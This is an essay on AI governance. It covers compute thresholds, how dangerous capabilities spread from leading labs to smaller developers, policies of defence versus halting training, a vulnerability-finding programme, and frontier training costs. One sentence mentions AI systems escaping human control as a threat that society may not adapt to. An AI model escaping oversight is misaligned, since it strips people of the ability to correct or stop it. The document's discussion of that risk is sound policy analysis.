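Both papers generously assume that the fixed-budget team gets the full 2.8-fold yearly improvement in algorithms. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the most important past improvements helped large training runs much more than small ones. If the small team's algorithms improved only 1.4-fold a year while the leader's improved 2.8-fold, the gap in loss would peak after 4.5 years at about 0.40, twice as high as with equal improvement. After ten years it would still be 0.29 instead of 0.09.

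Leaders may also keep improvements secret. Fogelson and colleagues accept that secrecy could slow convergence, but argue that it would still happen on bounded measures as long as some progress reached everyone. They say that gains favouring large training runs wouldn't change their results either, because these have the same effect as faster growth in the leader's spending. Both points hold in the long run, but it matters to legislators whether convergence takes five years or thirty.

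### What the results imply for the law

The 2025 paper describes a "governance window", a period when large organisations' models are clearly ahead of widely available ones. During this period, governments can aim rules at a few developers, and those developers can learn to handle powerful models before everyone has them. The window also gives a small group time to accumulate power. The authors expect limits on compute to be insufficient once it closes. "You can't expect the largest models to stay significantly more powerful for long," Lynch told Murray.

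A brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) concludes that governments may also need to regulate data sources, algorithmic innovations and emerging research. Neither the brief nor the paper explains how to do this. Rules on algorithms and research could affect universities and independent programmers as well as companies, so they would be much more intrusive than a duty on a few firms.

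The 2026 paper supports different policies for different capabilities. Where performance has a meaningful ceiling, controls on chips or large training runs only delay the spread of a capability, so governments have to prepare for many developers having it. Where there is no such ceiling, the same controls can preserve a lasting gap, and the greater worry becomes the power of the few leading companies. Fogelson and colleagues expect a mixture of the two cases.

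Sara Hooker is sceptical of compute thresholds for a different reason. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold to work. At the time she headed the research lab at Cohere, whose own paper, *The Limits of Thresholds*, turned her essay into advice for policymakers. Cohere develops models, so it had an interest in where governments set the thresholds, but her evidence can be judged separately from that interest.

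Hooker shows that small models often beat much larger ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, which had 176 billion. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best score from any model with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years. She attributes these gains to cleaner data, fine-tuning, distillation and tools, most of which add little to training compute. Letting a model do more computation when it answers adds no training compute, and she cites estimates that such techniques can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

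These comparisons show that a well-made small model can beat a poorly made or older large one, but not that it can beat the best large model. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) looked at 809 models and found that training compute explained only about a third of the variation in their MMLU-Pro scores, which fits Hooker's account. For the top-scoring models, though, compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance. So compute is a better guide to which models lead than to how capable the others are. Thompson also co-wrote both papers on meek models, so some of the best evidence that scale still matters at the frontier comes from the same research group.

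MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* also gives some reason to doubt that cheap models can catch up by using more inference compute. It finds that models trained with more compute score higher at every level of inference compute. Making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes roughly 25 times as much inference compute, and the substitution works best on easier tasks.

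Hooker's other main objection is that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Scaling laws predict loss fairly well, but many specific abilities improve erratically. This is also a problem for Gundlach and colleagues, who can only speculate that most abilities follow loss.

She would replace the fixed threshold with one adjusted each year to cover roughly the top 5 to 10 percent of models on an index of several risk measures. This would keep the regulator's workload steadier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. But a percentile threshold rises with the frontier, so in a few years it could exclude a small team's model that was as dangerous as today's best.

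Defenders of thresholds mostly accept that compute is a poor measure of risk, and they make a weaker claim for it than the one Hooker attacks. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, treat it as one tool among many, to be supplemented by capability tests. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends its use for duties such as registration, where a company covered by mistake only has to do some extra paperwork. That is a reasonable answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, but it doesn't address the dangerous models they miss.

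### Which measure suits a dangerous capability

Some dangers depend mainly on whether a model passes a fixed level of capability. Fogelson and colleagues give the examples of automating a phishing campaign and guiding a novice through key steps towards a weapon. Once a model can do such a task reliably, further improvement may add little harm, so a bounded measure is appropriate and small developers should eventually reach that level.

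Other dangers have no obvious ceiling, such as the number of targets an attacker can hit or the speed of the attacks. Some dangers depend on how attackers' models compare with defenders' tools. A model that finds software vulnerabilities is more dangerous if defenders have nothing better for finding and repairing them. In such cases the leading models' continuing advantage matters, and it may protect people if defenders can use those models.

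However, a small team can still reach a fixed level of danger even if the measure is unbounded. The leader will just be further ahead by then. In the table, the leader can complete a task of about 400 steps after ten years, and the team with $1,000 can do so after about nineteen. If a task of that length is enough to cause a catastrophe, it is little comfort that the leader can complete much longer ones by then.

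A team whose budget grows along with the leader's would take far less time. By the 2025 paper's figures, the leader's effective compute grows 14-fold a year, so a developer that always has a tenth of the leader's compute would reach each level about ten and a half months later, and one with a hundredth would take about 21 months. Small teams will take longer than this if the leader's methods work less well in smaller training runs or don't become available to everyone immediately.

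## The view that capability spreads after a delay, to be prepared for or prevented

If smaller developers reach each dangerous capability some time after the leaders, governments have to decide how to use the delay. Pilz and colleagues built a simple model of this delay in 2023, and researchers have proposed two quite different responses.

### Why the leaders arrive first and others follow

The model links money to performance in two steps. Chip prices determine how many operations a developer can buy with an investment i, written f_h(i). The available algorithms then determine how well a model trained with that many operations performs:

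performance = f_a(f_h(i))

As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, a given level of performance costs less each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and a given investment buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. The cost of training a model to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test, with 93 percent accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

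A better algorithm that brings an old capability within a small developer's budget also lets the largest developer reach higher performance. In the model, performance means a direct measure such as loss. A capability may appear only once performance passes some level, and the developer with the largest budget normally passes each level first.

To illustrate the delay, suppose that a model with dangerous capability X costs $1 billion to train in year 0, and that a model with a more dangerous capability, Y, costs ten times as much. A large company can spend $1 billion on each model, a small company $100 million and a university group $1 million. If a dollar buys 3.92 times as much effective compute each year as it did the year before, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues assumed, the cost of training each model falls tenfold about every 1.7 years.

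| Year | Cost of X | Cost of Y | Who can train X | Who can train Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $10 billion | Large company | Nobody |
| 1.7 | $100 million | $1 billion | Both companies | Large company |
| 3.4 | $10 million | $100 million | Both companies | Both companies |
| 5.1 | $1 million | $10 million | All three | Both companies |

Pilz and colleagues define the "critical period" as the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors. Its length depends on which actors are the concern. In the table, governments have 1.7 years to prepare for X if the first careless or hostile developer is the small company, and 5.1 years if that developer has only a university group's budget.

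The table leaves out several factors. The leaders' faster-growing budgets and secret methods tend to lengthen the delay for anyone training from scratch, but the delay ends at once if a leader publishes its weights or someone steals them. Developers also don't always notice what a model can do until many people are using it, so the useful part of the delay can start late.

Some dangers may not appear first at the largest developers. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that AlphaFold, the protein-structure predictor, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a three-thousandth of GPT-3's compute. A regulator watching only the biggest training runs would get no warning of a biological tool that needed so little compute.

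### Spending the delay on defence

In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz want large developers to test for dangerous capabilities and report what they find. This would give governments early warning without placing any duties on small teams.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the available time an "adaptation buffer". It begins when experts can clearly forecast that a dangerous capability is coming and ends when it is widely available. Governments can lengthen this period at either end. Trials that measure how much a model helps novices with biological work can allow earlier forecasts, and keeping the most advanced models private for a while can delay wide availability. Toner supports such limited delays but thinks most of the effort should go into making attacks harder and less damaging.

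*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides this effort into avoidance, defence and remedy. Avoidance aims to prevent the use of a model in an attack, defence to stop that use from causing initial harm, and remedy to limit the wider damage afterwards. The paper compares all three to adapting to climate change, as opposed to cutting emissions.

Suppose a terrorist group uses a model to attack a power grid. Avoidance could include international agreements to track and prosecute the attackers. Defence could mean using AI to find and repair weaknesses in the grid's software, and having operators share information about attacks. Remedies include backup power for hospitals and practice in restarting the grid. Toner would add a large programme to teach infrastructure operators about the attacks they are likely to face and help them change their security practices.

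The same division applies to biology. Screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences makes it harder to obtain the materials for a pathogen even when the knowledge is easy to get. Disease monitoring and stocks of protective equipment help stop an outbreak from spreading. Toner also suggests broad-spectrum antivirals and factories that can quickly increase vaccine production. She stresses that she is not an expert in either field and offers these measures as a sketch. Most of them don't require better AI, or any AI.

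Leaders' models can also help with defence. According to Pilz and colleagues, the defender's advantage is greatest against individuals and smaller against states or rich companies that can train nearly equivalent models. A leader whose models are only slightly better can still run many more copies of them. But some defences would need permission to act on sensitive networks without human approval, or to read private messages, so governments would have to accept new risks to use them.

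### A trial in software security

One project gives some evidence of how quickly defenders can use a delay. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, but did not release it to the public. The partners found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the first month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser.

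Progress was slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. By late May Anthropic had reported 530 serious bugs to its maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly. A serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, and users then had to install the patch before it protected them.

Glasswing verified at least 129,000 vulnerabilities between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams as Glasswing Finds 129,000* (2026). But VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a November analysis of the public record for open-source software, counted 37,966 findings, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 fixes.

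These figures make the defence look worse than it was. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that the public record leaves out what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products. The record also contains duplicates and mistakes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of the 34 published reports about it did not describe vulnerabilities. VulnCheck credits 442 catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic and knows of two that attackers have used. Still, finding vulnerabilities sped up far more than repairing them, at least where nobody was paid to do the repairs.

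In October Anthropic widened access for vetted security workers, with fewer restrictions for those who needed to simulate attacks. The Hacker News described one test of Claude Opus 5.5 in which safeguards blocked all 50 tasks for ordinary users, 46 for users approved for defensive work and none for users approved to simulate attacks. A company can restrict its own customers this way, but that doesn't slow a competitor training a similar model.

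### When the defences take longer than the delay

The best objection to relying on defence is that attackers may get the capability before the defences are ready. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a developer that gives selected defenders early access and later releases the model to everyone. The head start works only if the defenders finish deploying their defences before an adversary obtains an equivalent model and before the public release.

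If defenders finish at a constant rate μ, adversaries find a substitute at a constant rate λ, and the release comes after time τ, the probability of success is:

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In Commey's illustrative example, defenders need about five months on average to make repairs, and adversaries need a little over a year to find another model. With three months of early access, defenders finish first 42 percent of the time, and even an unlimited delay raises that to only 72 percent. If defenders needed two years on average, no delay could raise the figure above 34 percent. Holding the model back longer doesn't make up for slow repairs, because adversaries may find another model in the meantime.

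Commey also shows that withholding a model can delay defenders more than adversaries. A state may be able to steal the weights or buy access through intermediaries, while many ordinary defenders can do neither. If adversaries find substitutes faster than these defenders do, restriction gives them longer access than the defenders get. But public release also helps opportunistic attackers who would otherwise have had nothing comparable, so Commey doesn't conclude that developers should release everything.

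Defense is harder in biology than in software. *Small models, big threats* (2026) points out that designing and releasing a bioweapon with AI may be much easier than making a vaccine and getting it to a whole population. Pilz and colleagues add that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one. In such cases, the defenders' better model may help little.

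Institutions are also slow. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and measures whether it worked. They note that society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts to build resilience against AI "uneven and largely untested". Toner herself accepts that the buffer may be too short. She writes that she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval.

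### Stopping the training of dangerous models

The other policy would prevent the most dangerous models from existing. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers how governments could keep the option of halting advanced AI development if they later decide the risk is unacceptable. Barnett works at MIRI, a research institute that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI.

Under the regime he describes, states would ban training runs above a set amount of compute. To enforce the ban, they would move all clusters of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. They would use devices and inspections to check that nobody was using the chips for forbidden training. Each state would also have to let its rivals verify that it was complying. People could keep using existing models that weren't catastrophically dangerous.

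States would also have to restrict some research, because a fixed limit on compute becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Matching a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^25 FLOP after about two years at the slowest rate, or about seven months at the fastest. The restrictions would cover work that makes AI more capable in general, as well as methods for training one model across many scattered clusters, which would let developers avoid the monitored sites. States could enforce these restrictions by keeping track of leading researchers and interviewing them regularly.

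Barnett's main reason for acting before training is that training a model takes far more hardware than running it. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but he says a single cluster of a few chips can run it. The largest models can need more than that. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 chips to run it, according to Commey. Even so, training on Barnett's scale would take roughly 150 to 1,500 times as many. Governments might find every site that could train a frontier model and still miss thousands that could run one. Someone with 64 chips couldn't run nearly as many copies as a large company, but one copy may be enough for some attacks.

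Deleting a dangerous model wouldn't reliably remove the danger. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and developers make many copies during training, on different chips and at different stages. A government could delete every copy it knew about and still be unable to prove to a rival that none remained. Barnett therefore thinks that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, states would have to monitor both the training and the running of AI models, possibly on quite small clusters. If the weights became public, control might be impossible.

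This is a serious problem for a policy of preparation, which lets the leader build the dangerous model and then relies on the leader to protect it. A single theft could end the delay before the defences were ready. But Barnett's position might lead governments to ban a good deal of harmless work. His definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes any model that could substantially help to develop a more dangerous successor, or that could be modified to do so. He also admits that nobody knows how to identify the point at which restraint becomes impossible, so governments would have to act early.

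### The monitoring that restraint would need

Toner makes the best case against indefinite restraint by imagining that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept falling. Inspectors could begin with a few large facilities, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a fixed AI capability would similarly have to expand as the capability became cheaper, while becoming less effective.

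Real nuclear controls were easier to maintain because uranium enrichment stayed difficult. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that they still took an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Barnett can reply that AI has a physical bottleneck too, since a handful of factories make almost all the most advanced chips. This is a good answer as long as training a dangerous model takes a lot of chips. But the bottleneck doesn't help once a model is trained, or once better algorithms let someone train one on hardware that nobody monitors.

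Methods for checking compliance are also immature. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think countries could probably verify many agreements even at short notice, but only with great political will. They estimate that most of the methods need years of further research. One of the more promising methods would give a group of, say, 128 chips fast connections to each other but a slow connection to everything outside. The group could then run a model and send out text, but couldn't usefully join a much larger training run. Until such methods are ready, inspectors could visit data centres, count chips and install cameras.

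Some of those data centres may be on military sites. Barnett points to the START treaties as a precedent for inspecting them, since the United States and the Soviet Union allowed intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. He concedes that leaders are unlikely to accept anything similar for AI today, and that in extreme cases states might have to use military force to enforce an agreement. If a major power refused to join, others would have a strong reason to leave, because a dangerous model trained in one country would threaten them all.

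The disagreement is narrower than it appears. Toner limits her argument to people misusing AI, and is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escaped human control. She also sees more promise in chip controls that limit who can train frontier models than in controls meant to keep old capabilities from terrorists. Pilz and colleagues allow for restraint where attack is much easier than defence, but warn that a pause agreed by the leading developers would work only while few others could build the same models.

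The two policies treat small teams differently. Preparation could leave them free to train what they like, but the defences would then have to work against anyone who used their models. Under Barnett's regime, the size of a company would matter less than the chips it controlled. He would limit direct chip sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent computing power from large data centres. A small team could still do research there, within the limits on training and research, but its training would be monitored.

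## What frontier training costs, and what small labs have trained from scratch

The final training run for a frontier model, which produces the version a company releases, probably costs a few hundred million dollars. But the company may spend tens of billions a year on research, staff and computing. Whether a small team can compete depends on how much of that spending it can do without.

### What the leaders spend

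Anthropic is now the best-documented of the leading developers because it applied to list its shares in October 2026 and had to publish its accounts. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $11.6 billion. Its spending on compute and infrastructure rose to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. In all of 2023, it had spent $433 million.

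Part of the increase came from renting compute on short-term commitments. These covered half of the third quarter's compute, worth $5 billion, and Anthropic pays significantly more for them than under its multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A small developer that can't commit to renting chips for years ahead presumably always pays these higher prices.

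By early November, Anthropic had committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, with some contracts running for 20 years. The company had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) then proposed selling about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise another $56 to $63 billion before expenses.

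Data centres account for commitments this large. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, and another $0.9 billion a year to run. Developers can rent instead of building, but the rent has to cover the $38 billion. Anthropic plans to have partners build and manage data centres for it, and Forlini puts the rent on the first five-year leases at $125 billion.

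OpenAI's finances are less certain. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites leaked accounts for 2025, verified by the Financial Times, that show costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13 billion. Nearly half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Epoch thinks that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had slightly more computing power than Google DeepMind and that Anthropic had much less than either. From the electrical capacity of OpenAI's data centres, Epoch estimates that the company had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit of computing power.

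These totals overstate the cost of developing models because they include inference, the computing needed to answer customers' requests. Epoch AI has separated development costs from inference costs for Anthropic and for two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai). The two Chinese companies published detailed accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

| Millions of dollars | Anthropic, all of 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Zhipu, first half of 2025 |
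|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Inference compute | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other | (included above) | 86 | 48 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |

The Anthropic column is rougher than the other two because it predates the company's filing and relies on press reports of the company's own projections. Still, compute for research and development was the largest identified expense at all three companies, making up 42 percent of the total at Anthropic, 45 percent at MiniMax and 59 percent at Zhipu.

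The accounts don't list spending on data separately. Dolphin Research, which studied the Chinese companies for investors, says they disclose little about data in their filings because it raises compliance and privacy questions. Some spending on data is counted as compute, because developers use their own chips to generate artificial training text.

Staff cost less than compute, but still a lot. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that a junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Leading labs also recruit researchers from smaller rivals, so a small team may lose the people it most needs.

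### The price of one run

How much compute goes into one leading model is harder to find out, because companies rarely publish the number. In a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that most of its frontier models took no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training, and that many took "considerably less". Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this claim covers most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, so the largest, such as Mythos and Fable, may well have taken more.

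Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, convert training compute into money with this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

For the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, Denain and Wu use a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, or about 3.56 × 10^18 per hour. They assume that pretraining usually achieves between 15 and 35 percent of a chip's peak speed, a share known as utilisation, and that a chip rents for $1.50 to $3 an hour.

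A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 112 million chip-hours at 25 percent utilisation and costs $225 million at $2 per chip-hour. The full range of assumptions gives $120 million to $560 million. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, so a run with a lot of it would cost more. Anthropic trains on several kinds of chip and pays its own prices, so this is only a guide to scale. The estimate is consistent with *The price of the frontier*, in which Poleg tracks Epoch AI's estimates and finds that the most expensive run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's.

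On these numbers, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about 2 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A run a tenth that size, 10^25 FLOP, would cost about $22 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford.

The compute used in individual training runs has also grown less steadily than budgets. OpenAI once increased it about a hundredfold with each numbered generation of GPT, but Epoch AI found that GPT-5 took less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Meanwhile, companies kept building data centres, so they could quickly return to much larger runs if they thought it worthwhile.

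### Why most of the compute goes elsewhere

Before a final training run, a developer tries new methods on small models, repeats the promising ones at larger scales to see whether the gains persist, generates synthetic data, and trains some models it never releases. This work uses far more compute than the final run.

Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on all research and development compute with the cost of the final runs behind their released models. They allowed a delay of one quarter between the spending and the release. Their estimates were:

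| | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Zhipu | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The shares are uncertain. MiniMax's depends heavily on the cost of the final run for one video model, Hailuo 02, which might have been $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent, which is too low because the calculation removes their final runs but keeps the experiments that led to them. The shares also measure spending, not FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending.

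Still, an error of a factor of two wouldn't change the finding that experiments and other research cost several times as much as final runs. A small team that follows a larger developer may be able to skip some of those experiments. If OpenAI spends $4.5 billion finding out which methods work, a competitor that learns the answer from a published paper, a former employee or the behaviour of the finished model could in principle go straight to the final run.

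If followers could easily copy the leaders' recipe, they would put a larger share of their compute into final runs than the leaders do. MiniMax fits that prediction, although Anthropic has also accused it of training on Claude's outputs, which would be a further saving. Zhipu doesn't fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu rightly consider three companies too few to settle the matter. But even MiniMax spent more than three-quarters of its research compute on work other than final runs, which is evidence against the idea that followers can simply copy the recipe.

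### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million figure

The best-known claim about cheap training comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which said that DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, cost about $5.6 million to train. The following month it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and the news contributed to a sharp fall in American technology shares. Many people took the training figure to mean that a company could now build a frontier model for a few million dollars.

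The figure is believable as the price of a final run. At $2 an hour, $5.6 million rents 2.8 million chip-hours, or two thousand chips for about two months. DeepSeek did much of V3's training with 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster, and for that kind of arithmetic Denain and Wu put the H800's peak at 1.513 × 10^15 operations per second. With utilisation of 25 percent, the chips would have done:

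2.8 million × 3,600 × 1.513 × 10^15 × 0.25 ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

That is very close to the 4 × 10^24 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for R1, including the V3 base, so there is no need to assume that DeepSeek hid a much larger run.

*LLM History Series*, a set of slides on the field's history, points out that the $5.6 million leaves out staff, earlier runs and the infrastructure DeepSeek had built up over several years. It was therefore a mistake to treat the figure as the cost of developing the model.

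DeepSeek's $5.6 million covers only final runs. If those runs took the same share of its research compute as final runs did at MiniMax, Zhipu or OpenAI, its total research compute would have cost $25 million to $58 million. This is an illustration, not an estimate of DeepSeek's budget, partly because DeepSeek released other models around that time. Salaries would be extra. Zhipu's staff cost $72 million in the first half of 2025, about thirteen times the cost of V3's final run. A company that bought its chips would also have had to pay for them before it knew whether the model would work.

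However, V3's final run also cost less than the final runs of DeepSeek's Western rivals, so the costs DeepSeek left out don't explain all of the difference. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent a total of about $500 million in 2024 on final runs for released models.

The figure may also be closer to what a later team would spend. DeepSeek published V3's weights and described how it trained the model, so a new team that followed the same method wouldn't have to repeat all the research behind it. The team would still need good data and engineers who could keep two thousand chips working together. The leaders would have moved further ahead by then, but the cost of repeating a known run matters to a regulator worried about a fixed level of danger.

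### Labs that trained their own models on less

DeepSeek is one of several developers that have trained strong base models with less compute than the leaders. The table below lists their resources and compares their models with the best available. The training compute for MiniMax and Zhipu comes from reversing Denain and Wu's formula to convert spending on final runs into FLOP, and it covers all the models each company released in about a year. The figures for Moonshot's Kimi K2 and for Olmo 3 use the standard estimate of six operations per active parameter per token. Dashes mark figures missing here, some of which the companies may have published.

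| Developer and model | Staff | Money | Training compute | Standing at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 models (for comparison) | – | $141 billion raised; $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 | Mostly 10^26 FLOP or less | Among the leaders |
| DeepSeek, R1 (January 2025) | – | – | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | Close behind OpenAI on some benchmarks |
| Moonshot, Kimi K2 (July 2025) | – | – | About 3 × 10^24 FLOP | – |
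| Moonshot, Kimi K3 (July 2026) | – | – | – | Able to do many of the leaders' coding and agent tasks |
| Zhipu, GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Under 1,000 | $216 million on research compute, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | About 10^25 FLOP for a year's earlier models | Able to do many of the leaders' coding and agent tasks |
| MiniMax, 2025 models | Under 400 | $141 million on research compute in a year | About 10^25 FLOP for the year's models | Behind the frontier |
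| Reflection, Beam (October 2026) | – | Backing from Nvidia; large chip rentals | – | Behind Meta's best open-weight model |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 4 (October 2026) | – | – | – | Behind Meta's best open-weight model |
| Allen Institute for AI, Olmo 3 (2025) | – | – | About 10^24 FLOP | Ahead of open models of its size |

DeepSeek's R1 is the most striking entry because it came close to OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, on some benchmarks, possibly with a tenth of the training compute. That ratio relies on Epoch AI's estimate of 4 × 10^25 FLOP for o1, which Epoch AI calls speculative. The estimate assumes that OpenAI built o1 on an earlier model, GPT-4o, and that post-training added little compute. Epoch AI gives such estimates a wide margin of error, so the true ratio could be very different.

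R1 also looked stronger on tests than in use. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say that nobody used it for economically valuable work, but that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that produced most of Anthropic's growth. This is a much more serious challenge than a high score on a mathematics test, but it falls short of equality, since a model can do many of the same tasks and fail on the hardest ones. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3.1 Pro.

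K3 needs dozens of chips just to run, so training it must have been a large undertaking, whatever the size of Moonshot's staff. K2, a year earlier, had 32 billion active parameters and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. By the same formula, its final run would have cost around $7 million with 16-bit arithmetic, close to DeepSeek's figure for V3.

Western start-ups have done less well. Before Reflection released Beam, Olson (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that people familiar with the model expected it to trail the leading American models and compete with the best Chinese open-weight ones. Even that expectation may have been too optimistic. Meta released its open-weight model Muse Spark Open in the same week, and Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judged it smarter than both Beam and Mistral Large 4 but behind the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which were by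 then two and three months old. Meta's best models were closed, and ahead of all of these.

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation in Seattle, trains its Olmo models with far less compute than frontier developers use. The largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters and was trained on roughly six trillion tokens, which took about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Renting the chips for that would cost about $2.5 million under the assumptions above. Epoch AI notes that Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks while using a sixth as many tokens. Some of that efficiency came from training on the outputs of stronger models. Beating models of the same size is also far from matching the frontier, where a single run may use ninety times as much compute.

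### Which of these labs are really small

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. Based on the accounts, the two Chinese companies would together have spent about $624 million if they had kept spending at the same rate all year, compared with Anthropic's $6.8 billion.

The gap is narrower for research and development compute alone. On the same assumption, the two companies together would have spent about $555 million on it, and Anthropic spent 7.4 times as much. Anthropic spent about 22 times as much as MiniMax and about 11 times as much as Zhipu. Both count as small teams if that means having less than a tenth of a leader's compute, though Zhipu only just does, and a dollar may not buy the same number of operations in each country.

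Neither company is small by everyday standards. MiniMax has fewer than 400 employees and Zhipu fewer than 1,000, about three-quarters of them in research and development, by Dolphin Research's count. But at 2025 rates, their total spending was about $420 million and $620 million a year respectively, more than a university department or most start-ups could afford. Both would still have fallen below the $1 billion threshold in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute, even if it had applied to Chinese companies.

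Reflection is probably the best example of a new company that isn't short of compute. Olson reports that it signed "massive deals" to rent Nvidia servers from SpaceX and from Nebius, a cloud company. Its chief executive, Misha Laskin, has compared advanced models to big rocket ships, which take time to build. If the deals are as large as they sound, Reflection may be small only in staff, and a good model from it would not be evidence that compute has stopped mattering.

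DeepSeek is harder to classify. R1's training compute was about a tenth of the speculative figure for o1, which is right at the cutoff, but we can't tell from one run how much compute the company had for experiments. The same is true of Moonshot and Mistral.

Even the leading developers have few employees relative to their income. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that Anthropic earned about $14 million per employee and OpenAI about $6.5 million, more than any other technology company in a list of 2,000 large public firms.

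### Can a better method make up for a tenth of the compute?

Developers with less compute have a reason to be inventive. DeepSeek developed widely admired methods for saving memory and for reinforcement learning. A leader with an enormous training run at stake may prefer methods it already trusts, while a rival with less compute has more to gain from a risky idea that saves compute. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI takes this argument seriously but doubts that it is enough.

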